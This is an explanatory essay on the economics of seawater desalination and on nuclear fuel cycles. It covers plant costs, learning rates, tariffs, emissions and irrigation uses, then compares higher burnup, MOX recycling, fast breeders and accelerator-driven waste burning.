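On these figures, a thermodynamically perfect plant would still have to charge about 30.5 cents per cubic metre, a saving of 16%. Nobody could build one, because water flows through a membrane at a useful rate only if the pressure exceeds the thermodynamic minimum. Raising the interest rate from 5% to 7% would add 5 cents per cubic metre to the cost of the plant, almost as much as a perfect plant would save.

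Energy savings are worth more where electricity is expensive. At 10 cents per kWh, perfect efficiency would save 20 cents per cubic meter of water, but the water would also cost much more to begin with. Cheaper electricity would help such a plant more than a better membrane. If its power price fell from 10 cents to 3, a plant that uses 3 kWh per cubic meter would save 21 cents without any new desalination technology.

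### How fast the plants are getting cheaper

Since building the plant is the largest cost, the trend in construction costs matters more than the energy record. *Learning Curve for Seawater Reverse Osmosis Desalination Plants* (Caldera and Breyer, 2017) applied Wright's law to 4,237 plants that opened between 1977 and 2015 and found a learning rate of 15%, meaning that capital costs fell 15% with each doubling of total capacity. At that rate, halving the capital cost takes about 4.3 doublings, or 19 times today's capacity. If capacity grew by 10% a year, this would take 31 years. At Hassyan, halving the capital cost would save about 10 cents per cubic metre.

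The true learning rate may be lower. *Unraveling the Historical Economies of Scale and Learning Effects for Desalination Technologies* (Mayor, 2020) also found a rate of 15% with the usual method, but some of that fall in cost came from building larger plants. After removing the effect of size, it found that cost fell 12% with each doubling in the number of units. At that rate, halving the cost would take 43 times as many units.

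Mayor also found that the trend broke down after 2006, and expects slower learning from now on because engineers have already made most of the possible improvements. The break could partly reflect poor data, since the database had costs for fewer than half of reverse-osmosis projects and was especially patchy for those after 2000.

Multi-stage flash distillation, an older technology that boils seawater in a series of chambers at falling pressure, had a high learning rate of 30% by the same measure. Reverse osmosis still overtook it because it was cheaper to begin with and used far less energy.

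In *Multidimensional analysis of nexus technologies I*, a working paper from the research institute IIASA, Mayor (2018) projected capital costs for reverse osmosis under several assumptions about growth and learning. The table compares the main projections with Caldera and Breyer's forecasts. Mayor's figures are in 2010 dollars and start from an average of $1,350 in 2011–2016.

| Forecast | 2030, dollars per cubic metre of daily capacity | 2050 |
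|---|---|---|
| Caldera and Breyer, capacity growing 10% a year | 1,580 | – |
| Caldera and Breyer, capacity growing 20% a year | 1,340 | – |
| Mayor, moderate learning | 1,163 | 1,000 |
| Mayor, past trends continue | 1,123 | 883 |
| Mayor, construction boom | 901 | 453 |

If past trends continue, the cost of desalination falls by 35% by 2050. It falls by more than half only in the boom scenario, which requires the growth rate to double between 2020 and 2030.

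Some recent plants are already cheaper than these forecasts for 2030. Hassyan's $1,120 is about $800 in 2010 dollars. In 2026 the Emirati utility EtihadWE signed a contract for a Dh1.046 billion plant at Fujairah with a capacity of 60 million gallons a day (Varghese, 2026, *UAE to get new Dh1 billion desalination plant in Fujairah*). If these are imperial gallons, as is usual in the Emirates, that is roughly $1,040 per cubic metre of daily capacity.

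But these are very large plants, and the forecasts are for average ones. The Middle East is on track to add more than 10 million cubic metres of daily capacity by 2035 for more than $21 billion, according to GWI DesalData's *Middle East Desalination to Weather Conflict, But Iran Faces Potential Water Crisis* (2026). That is about $2,100 per cubic metre of daily capacity, almost twice Hassyan's unit cost, although the total may include pipelines and storage. It is too early to say that costs have fallen faster than the trend.

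### Record prices and the return of higher ones

Developers bid for desalination contracts by offering a tariff, the price at which they will sell the water over the life of the contract. Tariffs fell quickly after 2018. MEED's *Desalination tariffs and the race to the bottom* (2022) puts that year's winning bid for Saudi Arabia's Rabigh 3 plant at just over 53 cents per cubic metre, and the bid for Abu Dhabi's Taweelah plant soon afterwards at below 50. DEWA's *World's Lowest Water Tariff* (2020) announced a bid of 30.6 cents for Hassyan in February 2020. DEWA then held the tender again and in September reported a bid of 27.7 cents (DEWA, 2020).

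*Water scarcity in the Middle East* (2022), by the credit-rating company S&P Global, noted that tariffs had dropped from nearly $1 to below 30 cents and predicted that they would fall further as renewable power became cheaper.

The price at Hassyan rose the next year. The 2020 bid never led to a plant, and when the utility sought bids again for the same capacity, the lowest was 38.9 cents, 40% more than in 2020 (DEWA, 2023). General inflation accounted for about half of that increase. Much higher interest rates probably explain a good part of the rest, because financing makes up so much of the price. ACWA Power won with a bid of 36.5 cents for a plant 50% larger. Dubai Media Office's *DEWA selects Preferred Bidder* called this a world record, although DEWA had announced a lower bid three years earlier.

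The 36.5-cent price is better evidence than the 27.7-cent one because its plant is already partly complete. DEWA commissioned the first third in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zawya's *Dubai's DEWA to add 120 MIGD SWRO desalination capacity in 2026* (2026).

People in the industry disagree about where prices will go next. Estelle Brachlianoff, who runs the French water company Veolia, said in MEED's *Veolia CEO says water tariffs have room to improve* (2025) that there was "still room for tariffs to come down". By June 2026 the trade magazine was more doubtful, and its *Water tariffs may be nearing their floor* (2026) said resilience might be a bigger challenge than cost. That spring, fighting in the Gulf had damaged desalination plants in Iran and Bahrain.

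The cost breakdown supports something between these views. Halving the capital cost and reaching the ideal energy minimum would together bring Hassyan's price down to about 20 cents. Halving the capital cost would probably take decades, and reaching the energy minimum is impossible in practice. Prices could fall sooner if finance and solar power get cheaper, but both can also get more expensive, as the 2023 bids showed.

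### Why better membranes save so little energy

For about twenty years, researchers have tried to make membranes from carbon nanotubes, graphene and the protein channels that carry water into living cells. Water passes through these materials with very little friction. In theory, membranes made from them could be hundreds of times more permeable than today's.

In 2013 an engineer at Lockheed Martin told Reuters that the company's perforated graphene would need about a hundredth of the energy of existing filters. A seawater plant that uses 3 kWh per cubic metre would then need only 0.03 kWh, which is one twenty-fifth of the theoretical minimum for extracting even the first drop of fresh water. Checking the claim against that minimum would have ruled it out for seawater.

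The flow equation explains why more permeable membranes save little energy. They need less pressure above the osmotic pressure to produce the same flow, but they don't change the osmotic pressure, and current membranes already work fairly close to that limit. Patel and colleagues modelled a membrane with a permeability of 100 litres per square metre per hour per bar, compared with 2 or 3 for those now in use. The energy needed for typical seawater fell by only 3.4%, from 1.92 to about 1.85 kWh per cubic metre. At 3 cents per kWh, this saves a fifth of a cent per cubic metre.

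More permeable membranes could also save money because a plant would need fewer of them. But fast flow through the membrane leaves a layer of concentrated salt against it, which raises the osmotic pressure there. Fast flow also makes the surface clog faster. The savings would be limited anyway, since membranes account for only about an eighth of equipment costs.

Patel and colleagues instead recommend working on membranes that let less salt through. Israeli plants, for example, must keep chloride below 20 parts per million. Current membranes can't achieve that in one pass, so the plants treat the water again. Better membranes could eliminate the second pass, along with the pumps and electricity it requires. The new materials look promising for this, but researchers have not yet learned to make large sheets of them without tears and other defects that let salt through.

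Changing how the plant works could save more energy than changing the membrane. In batch reverse osmosis, the plant recirculates a fixed amount of seawater and raises the pressure gradually as the salt builds up, much like the ideal machine in the derivation above, so it avoids the single-stage minimum. Davis's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* reports on a Purdue University study that used data from 39 plants. The researchers are now building a test site 40 times larger than their first pilot to compare batch and ordinary designs side by side. Even if the batch design works perfectly, the saving can't exceed the 6 cents calculated earlier for electricity at 3 cents per kWh.

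### Solar evaporation and plants on the seabed

Other inventors want to avoid electricity altogether. In a solar evaporator, sunlight heats a dark, porous material floating on seawater, and a cover collects the vapour as fresh water. *Chinese tech makes desalinating seawater cheaper* (Peng, 2026) describes a prototype that ran for a year. Its material absorbed 90% of the sunlight and cut the energy needed for evaporation by 46%. Its water irrigated five square metres of farmland through one growing season.

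Although sunlight is free, the equipment to collect it costs money, and evaporation needs a lot of sunlight. Evaporating a cubic metre of water normally takes about 670 kWh of heat. A square metre in a sunny place receives around 6 kWh a day, so an evaporator of that size would yield about 15 litres a day at the efficiency reported for the prototype. A solar panel of the same size would produce about 1.2 kWh of electricity a day, enough for a reverse-osmosis plant to make 400 litres. The evaporators would have to cover roughly 55 square kilometres to match Hassyan's output.

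Designers can improve on 15 litres by using the heat from condensing vapour to evaporate more water. Large thermal plants already do this and need only about 70 kWh of heat per cubic metre. At that rate, the daily yield would rise to nearly 90 litres per square metre, still far less than the solar panel makes possible. Patel and colleagues likewise conclude that better light-absorbing materials would do little for solar desalination.

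The prototype's developers expect its water to cost less than bottled water after two years of use. That is an easy target, because bottled water often costs several hundred dollars per cubic metre, around a thousand times as much as Hassyan's water. Solar evaporators may suit remote villages and emergencies, where a few litres are valuable and nobody can maintain a pump, but they have little chance of lowering the price of water for a city.

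Deep-sea desalination makes more sense physically. Companies such as Flocean in Norway and OceanWell in California plan to put membranes several hundred metres down, where the weight of the sea provides the pressure. At 400 metres this is about 40 bar, well above the osmotic pressure of seawater. A pump still has to lift the fresh water to the surface, which takes about 1.1 kWh per cubic metre from that depth, before losses.

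The plant saves energy because its pump doesn't have to pressurise the brine. It can therefore take only a little fresh water from a large flow of seawater, which avoids the penalty for high recovery. Deep water also contains fewer algae and needs less cleaning. A reasonable guess is that such a plant could save 1 to 1.5 kWh, worth 3 to 4.5 cents at Gulf electricity prices and several times more where power is expensive.

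However, the owner has to lay a pipe and a power cable to the plant and repair machinery deep underwater. A 20% increase in Hassyan's capital cost would add about 4 cents per cubic metre and cancel most of the saving. Deep-sea plants therefore look most useful on steep coasts with expensive electricity and little spare land. Their capital costs will remain a guess until companies have run full-size plants for several years.

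### What earlier forecasters expected

The US government began looking for cheap desalination in 1952, and its Office of Saline Water led the search for two decades. Early cost goals were about $125 per acre-foot for cities and $40 for farms, or roughly $1.17 and $0.37 per cubic metre in 2023 dollars.

The goal for cities took about fifty years to reach. In 2005 the Ashkelon plant in Israel was selling water for about 53 cents per cubic metre, or about 83 cents in 2023 dollars. Hassyan's price is just under the goal that officials set for farms seventy years earlier, but Hassyan is an unusually cheap plant, and its price doesn't include delivery to a field.

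The office was also wrong about which technology would succeed. It built five demonstration plants around 1960, none of which used reverse osmosis. Three distilled the water, one removed the salt with an electric current, and one froze the seawater and melted the ice. But the office funded laboratory research on membranes, including work that led to today's thin polyamide films. Its research funding did much more to lower the price of water than its demonstration plants did.

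In April 1961 President Kennedy said that cheap fresh water from the sea would "dwarf any other scientific accomplishments". Opening one of the demonstration plants in Freeport, Texas, that June, he predicted that the decade would bring growing evidence that people could desalinate water at an economic price, and that deserts would then bloom. The first prediction was vague enough to be partly right, since several Gulf cities and dry islands were using desalinated water by 1970. The second was wrong, and even now desalination supplies less than 1% of the fresh water that people take from nature.

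In 1968, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee proposed "agro-industrial complexes" on desert coasts, but nobody built one. Large nuclear reactors would have powered fertiliser factories and distilled around a billion gallons of seawater a day for irrigation, more than four times Hassyan's capacity.

The plan depended on nuclear power becoming very cheap, but American reactors became much more expensive. One early proposal was for a nuclear power and desalination plant on an artificial island off southern California. Its backers gave up in 1968, the year the Oak Ridge study came out, after the estimated cost rose from $444 million to $765 million. The engineering was sound, though. A Soviet reactor on the Caspian Sea supplied the city now called Aktau with desalinated water from 1973 until 1999.

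## What cheaper desalination would do for emissions cuts and adaptation

The price of water from large reverse-osmosis plants might one day fall as low as about 20 cents per cubic metre, compared with 36.5 cents at Hassyan. That saving would hardly change global emissions or the price of hydrogen. It could make planting trees in deserts noticeably cheaper, but dry coastal cities would benefit most.

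### Emissions from the plants themselves

Estimates of the world's desalination capacity vary widely. The EU Blue Economy Observatory gives two figures for 2024, 135 million and 91.5 million cubic metres a day. The market-research firm Global Water Intelligence expects 150 million by 2029, a quarter more than in 2025, according to The Independent. That implies about 120 million in 2025, or 44 billion cubic metres a year if every plant ran all the time.

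In *Global energy consumption of water treatment technologies*, Magni, Jones and colleagues estimate that desalination used 205 to 361 billion kWh in 2019 to produce 33 billion cubic metres of water. That is 6 to 11 kWh per cubic metre, compared with about 3 kWh for a good reverse-osmosis plant. Most of the gap comes from old plants that boil seawater. Multi-stage flash plants, which work this way, made up a fifth of capacity but used more than half of the energy.

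Generating electricity emitted an average of 435 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Multiplying that by desalination's annual electricity use gives 120 to 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 0.3% to 0.5% of the world's energy-related emissions, which the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts at 38.4 billion tonnes.

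This figure is rough because Magni and colleagues add heat and electricity together, and a plant that burns gas for heat has different emissions from one that runs on the grid. But *Projections of future desalination capacity and related risks of maladaptation* (Andrijevic, Vinca and colleagues, 2026) implies a similar total, around 200 million tonnes. PBS's *What you need to know about desalination* reports a much higher 500 to 850 million. Even the lower end of that range would mean emissions of 11 kg per cubic metre of water, about as much as from generating 26 kWh of average grid electricity. For emissions to be that high, nearly every plant would have to be an old thermal one, but more than 80% of capacity now uses membranes.

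Better technology could cut only part of this small total. If every plant in the world already used reverse osmosis, a breakthrough that reduced their energy use to the thermodynamic minimum would cut emissions by about 37 million tonnes a year, or 0.1% of world emissions. Replacing the remaining thermal plants with existing reverse-osmosis technology would cut more, perhaps 60 to 90 million tonnes a year.

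Clean electricity matters more than either. Desalinating a cubic metre of water with 3 kWh of average grid power emits 1.3 kg of carbon dioxide, which does 30 cents of harm at the EPA's estimate of $230 a tonne. That is almost as much as the Hassyan plant charges for the water. Running a plant on solar power avoids nearly all of these emissions.

Emissions from desalination could grow as more countries build plants. Andrijevic and colleagues project a peak of 550 million tonnes a year around 2070 if the world develops quickly on fossil fuels, and no emissions after 2070 if it develops quickly and decarbonises. The fossil-fuel projection looks too pessimistic. It assumes that thermal plants will still have 30% of world capacity in 2050, according to the supplement to *Future trends of desalination and wastewater treatment accounting for risks of maladaptation*, the journal version of this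 work, but their share is already below 20%.

*Global energy, costs, and emissions from reverse osmosis desalination* (Sangiorgio, 2025) estimates that relieving water scarcity everywhere in a world 3°C warmer would take up to 1,669 billion kWh a year and emit up to a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 600 grams per kWh, but the IEA expects the world's grids to average 360 grams by 2030. At 360 grams, desalinating the same water would emit about 600 million tonnes.

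### Water for hydrogen

Water is one-ninth hydrogen by weight, so making a kilogram of hydrogen takes at least nine litres of water. Purification and cooling can raise this to perhaps 30 litres. At $1 per cubic metre, which is expensive for desalinated water, the water costs 0.9 to 3 cents per kilogram of hydrogen. At Hassyan's price, it costs 0.3 to 1.1 cents.

Even free water would therefore take no more than a few cents off the price of a kilogram of hydrogen, compared with the $2 target in the forecast imagined earlier. Desalination also uses very little energy, about 0.03 kWh for the nine litres needed to make a kilogram of hydrogen, which stores 33 kWh.

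Desalination lets companies make hydrogen in sunny deserts without taking water from households and farms. *Green Hydrogen Production Technologies and Feedstock Limitations* projects that water withdrawals for clean hydrogen will grow from 2.2 to 12.1 billion cubic metres a year over 25 years. That is only about 0.3% of the fresh water people withdraw, but it could be a serious burden on a dry region. Existing desalination plants can supply the water at a price that would add very little to the cost of making hydrogen.

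### Watering forests on dry land

Growing trees take carbon dioxide from the air and store the carbon in wood, roots and soil. A great deal of empty land is too dry for forests but could support them if irrigated with desalinated water. Caldera and Breyer, who estimated the learning rate for desalination plants, also modelled forests irrigated this way worldwide from 2030 to 2100.

In Caldera and Breyer's model, solar and wind power run reverse-osmosis plants on the nearest coast, and pumps send the water inland to drip pipes buried among the trees. The forests contain eight species suited to hot climates. They assume that the trees get water for the full 70 years, that nobody cuts them down, and that they eventually store carbon about as fast as a mature tropical forest. On bare land, trees cover at most a fifth of the ground. The model also sets the cost of capital at 5% a year in every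 country, which is optimistic for Chad or Sudan.

The forests store 730 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, more than two-thirds of the remaining carbon budget for 2°C. The average cost falls from €457 a tonne in 2030, when the trees are small and the pipes are new, to about €100 by 2100. At some coastal sites it falls to €50 by 2070.

Storing one tonne takes 198 cubic metres of water on average, so each 10 cents off the price of a cubic metre cuts the cost of storage by about $20 per tonne. Suppose water costs 36.5 cents per cubic metre at the plant, as at Hassyan, and pumps and pipes to the trees add 23.5 cents, for a total of 60 cents. (Caldera and Breyer's own average falls from about 67 cents to 50.) The water for one tonne then costs 198 × $0.60, or $119, before the cost of land, drip pipes and upkeep. A breakthrough that halved the price at the plant would save 18 cents per cubic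 metre, which would lower the water cost by $36 per tonne to $83.

That is a much larger effect than on hydrogen, and it could make worthwhile some planting that is now too expensive. But storing all 730 billion tonnes would take about 2,000 billion cubic metres of water a year, nearly 50 times the world's present desalination capacity and about half of all the fresh water people now withdraw.

I think electricity is a bigger problem than the price of water. Desalinating and pumping enough water for irrigated forests to store a tonne of carbon dioxide takes about 1,000 kWh by the end of the century, and more before then. If a coal plant supplied that electricity, it would emit as much carbon dioxide as the trees stored. Solar panels would avoid those emissions, but the same electricity could instead replace coal power and avoid about a tonne immediately. Irrigated forests therefore make sense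 mainly after a region has cleaned up its grid, or where the panels are too far from any coal plant to replace it.

The carbon also has to stay in the forest. Fire could release it, and so could the loss of irrigation if a government stopped paying for water. Caldera and Breyer leave open whether the forests could survive without irrigation after 70 years. They suggest that trees would bring some extra rain, but in their model at most 26% of the evaporated water falls again as local rain, so most forests would probably need irrigation indefinitely.

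Dark trees absorb more sunlight than pale sand, which warms the surface and cancels some of the cooling from stored carbon. *Disentangling the soil and atmospheric stress on carbon sequestration* (2025), a study of a Mediterranean pine forest, estimates that about half of that cooling is lost. If so, the $119 of water in the worked example buys only half a tonne's worth of cooling. The study still favours planting drylands and suggests that at least 9 million square kilometres are suitable.

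Estimates of how long the warming would outweigh the cooling range from about six years, in modelling of large forests in the Sahel and Australia, to decades, based on measurements at Yatir, a planted forest in southern Israel. Caldera and Breyer reply that irrigated forests may behave differently, because a shortage of moisture causes much of the extra heating. That is plausible, but it needs testing before governments plant forests on a large scale.

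Land is less of an objection than for ordinary tree planting, because the forests would mostly avoid existing farms. But once a desert has a reliable water supply, farmers may want the land too. The brine would be harder to manage. At the current world average of 1.5 cubic metres of brine for each cubic metre of fresh water, storing a tonne would send about 300 cubic metres of brine back to the sea. Brine can harm marine life by changing the water's salinity, temperature and chemistry, according to the United Nations' *Desalination and salt production (liquid salt)*. Good outfalls dilute it quickly, and companies can extract some of the minerals, but no one has used either method on volumes like these.

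The forests would also be slow to help, because trees take about 20 years to start storing carbon quickly. By mid-century, they could remove only 0.26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 1% of current emissions, at a cost of €50 to €100 a tonne. Caldera and Breyer expect machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air to cost about €100 a tonne by then, so these machines would compete with irrigated forests in most places.

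### What cities and farmers can pay

A person who uses 150 litres a day needs about 55 cubic metres of water a year, which costs $20 at Hassyan's price and $55 at $1 per cubic metre. Households in many rich cities already pay more than $1 per cubic metre for tap water, so desalination is affordable there without a breakthrough. Barcelona got 33% of its drinking water from desalination during the 2024 drought, up from 3% in 2021. Morocco plans to reach 60% by 2030, according to the IEA.

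Cheaper plants would matter more in poorer countries. *An Economic Assessment of the Global Potential for Seawater Desalination to 2050* (2017) compared city water prices with the cost of desalination in 140 coastal countries. In 2015, about 550 million people lived within 165 km of the sea in countries where the price covered the cost. The study projects that this number will reach 1.77 billion by 2050, partly because plants will get cheaper and partly because growing countries will charge more for water. Many of these people won't need desalination because they will have cheaper sources of water.

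Farmers can rarely pay as much as cities. Desalinated irrigation water in Europe costs €0.50 to €2 per cubic metre, while farmers often pay €0.05 to €0.35 for water from rivers and reservoirs, according to the EU Blue Economy Observatory. The Observatory adds that these low prices often understate what the water is worth.

Whether farmers can afford desalinated water depends on the crop. Growing a tonne of wheat takes roughly 1,000 cubic metres of water, and the wheat sells for about $250. At Hassyan's price, a farmer using only desalinated water would spend $365 on water to grow it. Even at 20 cents per cubic metre, the water would cost $200. A tonne of tomatoes needs about 100 cubic metres and sells for at least $500, so water at 50 cents per cubic metre would cost no more than a tenth of the revenue.

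Farmers in south-eastern Spain use desalinated water mainly on fruit, vegetables and grapes, and those in Cyprus use it mainly on citrus. During droughts, it can supply 50% to 80% of irrigation in Spain's Murcia region. Orchard growers have a particular reason to pay for it, because losing their trees would mean losing many years of harvests. Farmers have to blend the water or add minerals, since it lacks nutrients and can contain enough boron to poison plants.

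Pumping water inland adds a cost that better membranes cannot remove. Lifting a cubic metre by 100 metres takes about 0.35 kWh with ordinary pumps, which costs about 1 cent at 3 cents per kWh. Caldera and Breyer's forest model has an average lift of 1,200 metres in Iran. Pumping there would use more energy than desalination, and the pipeline would add to the cost. Caldera (2020), in *The role of renewable energy based seawater reverse osmosis (SWRO)*, projected a delivered price in Iran of €1.0 to €3.5 per cubic metre by 2030, and €0.32 to €1.66 in most places for 2050.

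Cheap desalination would help coastal cities, industry and growers of high-value crops much more than inland grain farmers. Sangiorgio finds that poor, dry countries in Africa and Asia would struggle most to pay for the plants and the electricity. Halving the cost of a plant would help these countries, but so would cheaper loans.

### More water, or less waste

Australia shows how a new supply can weaken the incentive to save water. During the drought of the early 2000s, Southeast Queensland concentrated on reducing demand and cut water use per person by 40% in a decade. Perth built desalination plants instead. Its water use fell by only about 10%, and the energy needed to supply each cubic metre doubled, the IEA reports. The two regions differ in other ways, and Perth may have needed the water regardless, so desalination does not explain the whole gap.

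Cheaper water could raise emissions in the same way. If lower prices led the world to double its desalination with plants that use 3 kWh per cubic metre, emissions would rise by about 57 million tonnes a year on today's average grid. That is more than making every existing plant perfectly efficient would save.

Irrigation offers the largest chance to avoid this. Caldera estimated that the world could need 4.4 billion cubic metres of desalinated water a day by 2050 if farmers kept irrigating as they do now, but only 1.7 billion in the most optimistic scenario for improving irrigation. Both figures are far above what anyone is likely to build, but the difference between them suggests that improving irrigation would relieve much more scarcity than any foreseeable fall in the price of desalination.

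### The effect on the social cost of carbon

Cheaper desalination would lower the social cost of carbon by reducing damage from drought. The reduction would come only from preventing damage that today's plants could not, and from any savings on water that people would have bought anyway.

The 1,669 billion kWh in Sangiorgio's scenario would make about 560 billion cubic metres of water a year at 3 kWh per cubic metre. A breakthrough that cut the cost by 18 cents per cubic metre would save about $100 billion a year, or less than 0.1% of current world output of roughly $120 trillion. In the model Lomborg uses, unchecked warming costs about 3% of output, so the saving would equal just under 3% of that damage. If the social cost of carbon fell by the same proportion, EPA's $230 estimate would drop to about $224.

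The effect could be smaller, because population growth would cause much of that scarcity even without warming. It could also be larger if cheap water prevented losses that people now bear. Drought costs the EU and UK about €9 billion a year, and farming accounts for 39% to 60% of that, depending on the region. But many of the farm losses are in grain and other field crops, whose growers could not afford desalinated water even at 20 cents. On these figures, a government that expected the breakthrough would have reason to drop only the emissions cuts that cost between about $224 and $230 a tonne.

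## How nuclear fuel cycles could use more uranium and leave less waste

Today's reactors split less than 1% of the uranium mined for them, so nuclear power has much more room to improve than reverse-osmosis desalination, which already runs fairly close to its physical minimum energy use. Physicists showed in the 1950s that a reactor could turn most of the remaining uranium into fuel. No country does this on an industrial scale yet. Doing so would reduce some kinds of waste far more than others.

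### A year of fuel in an ordinary reactor

A typical water-cooled reactor supplying one gigawatt of electricity takes in 21.9 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, according to the US National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023), a study that Congress requested.

Making that fuel requires much more uranium. Only 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split easily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which they hardly ever split. An enrichment plant therefore concentrates the uranium-235 and sets aside a large remainder, called depleted uranium. The amount mined for each tonne of fuel is

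(share in fuel − share in remainder) / (share in natural uranium − share in remainder)

Making one tonne of fuel with 4.2% uranium-235 takes 8.6 tonnes of natural uranium if the uranium left over from enrichment contains 0.25%. One year's fuel then takes about 188 tonnes, of which 166 never enter the reactor.

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases heat, two or three more neutrons and two lighter atoms, called fission products. Uranium-238 absorbs some of these neutrons and turns into plutonium. Some of this plutonium also splits, supplying roughly a third of the reactor's energy. Other plutonium atoms absorb more neutrons and become heavier elements such as americium and curium. Physicists call these two elements and neptunium the minor actinides.

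Every split atom releases about the same energy, so the heat a reactor produces determines how many fission products it makes. Splitting one kilogram yields 939 megawatt-days of heat. The reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity, so it needs about 1.1 million megawatt-days of heat a year and must split nearly 1.2 tonnes, about 5% of the fuel and 0.6% of the uranium mined.

| Part of the spent fuel | Tonnes a year | Why it matters |
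|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 20.4 | Weakly radioactive and reusable |
| Plutonium | 0.24 | Usable as fuel; half of its main isotope is left after 24,000 years |
| Minor actinides | 0.02 | Americium gives off much of the heat after the first century |
| Fission products | 1.2 | Give off most of the heat for several decades; a few kinds last far longer |

### Burning the fuel for longer

The simplest improvement is to get more heat from each kilogram of fuel before replacing it, which engineers call higher burnup. Ordinary fuel yields about 50 megawatt-days per kilogram. The American company TerraPower is designing a sodium-cooled reactor, Natrium, whose fuel should yield 150. Natrium should also turn 41% of its heat into electricity. According to the National Academies, these two changes would cut spent fuel to about a quarter of the usual amount.

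The Natrium reactor would not save uranium. Its fuel must contain 16.7% uranium-235, and enriching it that far leaves about 15% more depleted uranium, or some 25 extra tonnes a year. The reactor takes in 16 tonnes less fuel a year, so miners would have to supply about 9 tonnes more each year than they do now.

Natrium would make about a fifth fewer fission products for the same electricity, entirely because it turns more of its heat into electricity. But each tonne of its spent fuel would contain three times as many fission products and give off correspondingly more heat. The plutonium would stay in the fuel.

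### Recycling once

A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium with a solvent. Operators seal the remaining fission products and minor actinides in glass. Another plant blends the plutonium with depleted uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, for ordinary reactors. A few countries have done this for several decades, according to *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing*, a guide from the American utility research institute EPRI.

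Recycling plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel modestly increases the energy obtained from mined uranium. A year's 240 kilograms of plutonium, diluted to about 9%, makes 2.7 tonnes of MOX, so each tonne of mined uranium yields about 12% more energy. Enriching and reusing the recovered uranium as well can roughly double that gain.

A repository would receive 2.7 tonnes of spent MOX and about 1.2 tonnes of other waste sealed in a larger mass of glass, instead of 21.9 tonnes of spent fuel. But one pass through a reactor removes only about 30% of the plutonium, and what remains is harder for slow neutrons to split. Spent MOX also contains more americium and curium than ordinary spent fuel, and decades later a tonne of it still gives off more than twice as much heat.

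France adopted MOX largely because it had a reprocessing industry and a growing stock of plutonium, but too few of the fast reactors meant to use it. The National Academies conclude that recycling fuel once would bring the United States no significant benefit while uranium remains plentiful, and would add to the cost of nuclear power.

### Recycling repeatedly in fast reactors

Water slows neutrons down, so a fast reactor uses a coolant such as liquid sodium or lead. In a water-cooled reactor, a plutonium-239 atom is about 98 times as likely to split as a uranium-238 atom is to absorb a neutron. In a sodium-cooled reactor, the ratio is only about 8. A fast reactor therefore needs richer fuel, but it turns uranium-238 into plutonium much more readily. Each plutonium atom that splits also releases more neutrons, leaving more to make new fuel.

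A reactor's conversion ratio is the amount of splittable material it produces divided by the amount it consumes. Reactors with a ratio above one are called breeders, and those with a ratio below one are called burners. Breeders save uranium, while burners get rid of plutonium and minor actinides, so a single reactor cannot maximize both benefits at once.

The National Academies describe a system that gets 60% of its electricity from fast breeders and 40% from ordinary reactors, and recycles plutonium and uranium between them. Once fully running, it needs 1.33 tonnes of natural uranium per gigawatt-year, compared with 188 for the once-through cycle, so each tonne yields about 140 times as much energy. The depleted uranium left over from one year of ordinary operation could supply such a system for more than a century.

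Starting a breeder is harder, because it needs a large first load of plutonium. Superphénix, a 1.2-gigawatt fast reactor that France connected to the grid in 1986, needed more than five tonnes. An ordinary one-gigawatt reactor would take over twenty years to make that much.

How much long-lived waste remains depends on the losses in reprocessing. Suppose each pass through a reactor splits a share b of the plutonium and minor actinides, and reprocessing then loses a share ℓ of what is left. If the operator keeps recycling, the share that eventually ends up as waste is

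ℓ(1 − b) / [b + ℓ(1 − b)]

At Natrium's burnup, b is about 16%. Better chemistry that cut losses from 1% to 0.1% per pass would reduce the final waste from 5% of the material to 0.5%. The formula assumes that minor actinides also go back into the reactor. The 60–40 system sends them to the repository, so its long-lived waste would be considerably larger.

### Using an accelerator to destroy the waste

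Fuel that contains a lot of minor actinides makes an ordinary chain reaction hard to control. An accelerator-driven system avoids this problem by using a core that can't sustain a chain reaction on its own. The accelerator fires protons at a heavy metal target, which releases neutrons into the core. The chain reaction stops if the beam stops. The neutrons transmute the long-lived atoms, mostly by splitting them.

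In a typical design, each generation of neutrons is 97% as large as the one before, so one neutron from the target leads to about 33 in total. A proton with an energy of one billion electronvolts releases around 25 neutrons from the target. These neutrons and the generations that follow cause about 320 fissions, which release about 65 times the proton's energy. A burner producing 800 megawatts of heat would therefore need a beam of about 12 megawatts.

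An ordinary one-gigawatt reactor makes about 22 kilograms of minor actinides a year, and splitting them over a year would release an average of 57 megawatts of heat. An 800-megawatt burner could therefore serve about 14 reactors at best. Burning the actinides would raise the energy from each tonne of mined uranium by only about 2%, so it would treat waste but save almost no uranium.

The table compares the four approaches with today's once-through cycle. The waste figures for recycling leave out the glass.

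| Approach | Energy per tonne of mined uranium | High-level waste for the same electricity | Heat | Plutonium and minor actinides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher burnup (Natrium) | about 5% less | about 6 tonnes instead of 22 | about 3 times as much per tonne | remain in the fuel |
| One recycling as MOX | 12% to 25% more | about 4 tonnes | spent MOX more than twice as hot per tonne | plutonium down by about 30% |
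| Repeated recycling in fast reactors | about 140 times as much | about 1.3 tonnes | little change at first, much less after a century if minor actinides are recycled | as little as 0.5% to 5% left |
| Accelerator burning minor actinides | about 2% more | depends on what happens to the plutonium | less after the first century | minor actinides greatly reduced |

### What "less waste" can mean

Advocates of a new reactor can truthfully say that it leaves less waste even if it leaves more by another measure. The gas-cooled Xe-100, from the American company X-energy, for example, uses tiny coated uranium particles inside graphite balls about the size of a billiard ball. The uranium burns for so long that the reactor needs far fewer tonnes of it than an ordinary one. But each ball contains only about 7 grams of uranium, so producing a gigawatt-year would use up nearly 800,000 of them. The balls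 alone would take up about 90 cubic metres, roughly ten times the volume of ordinary spent fuel from producing the same energy.

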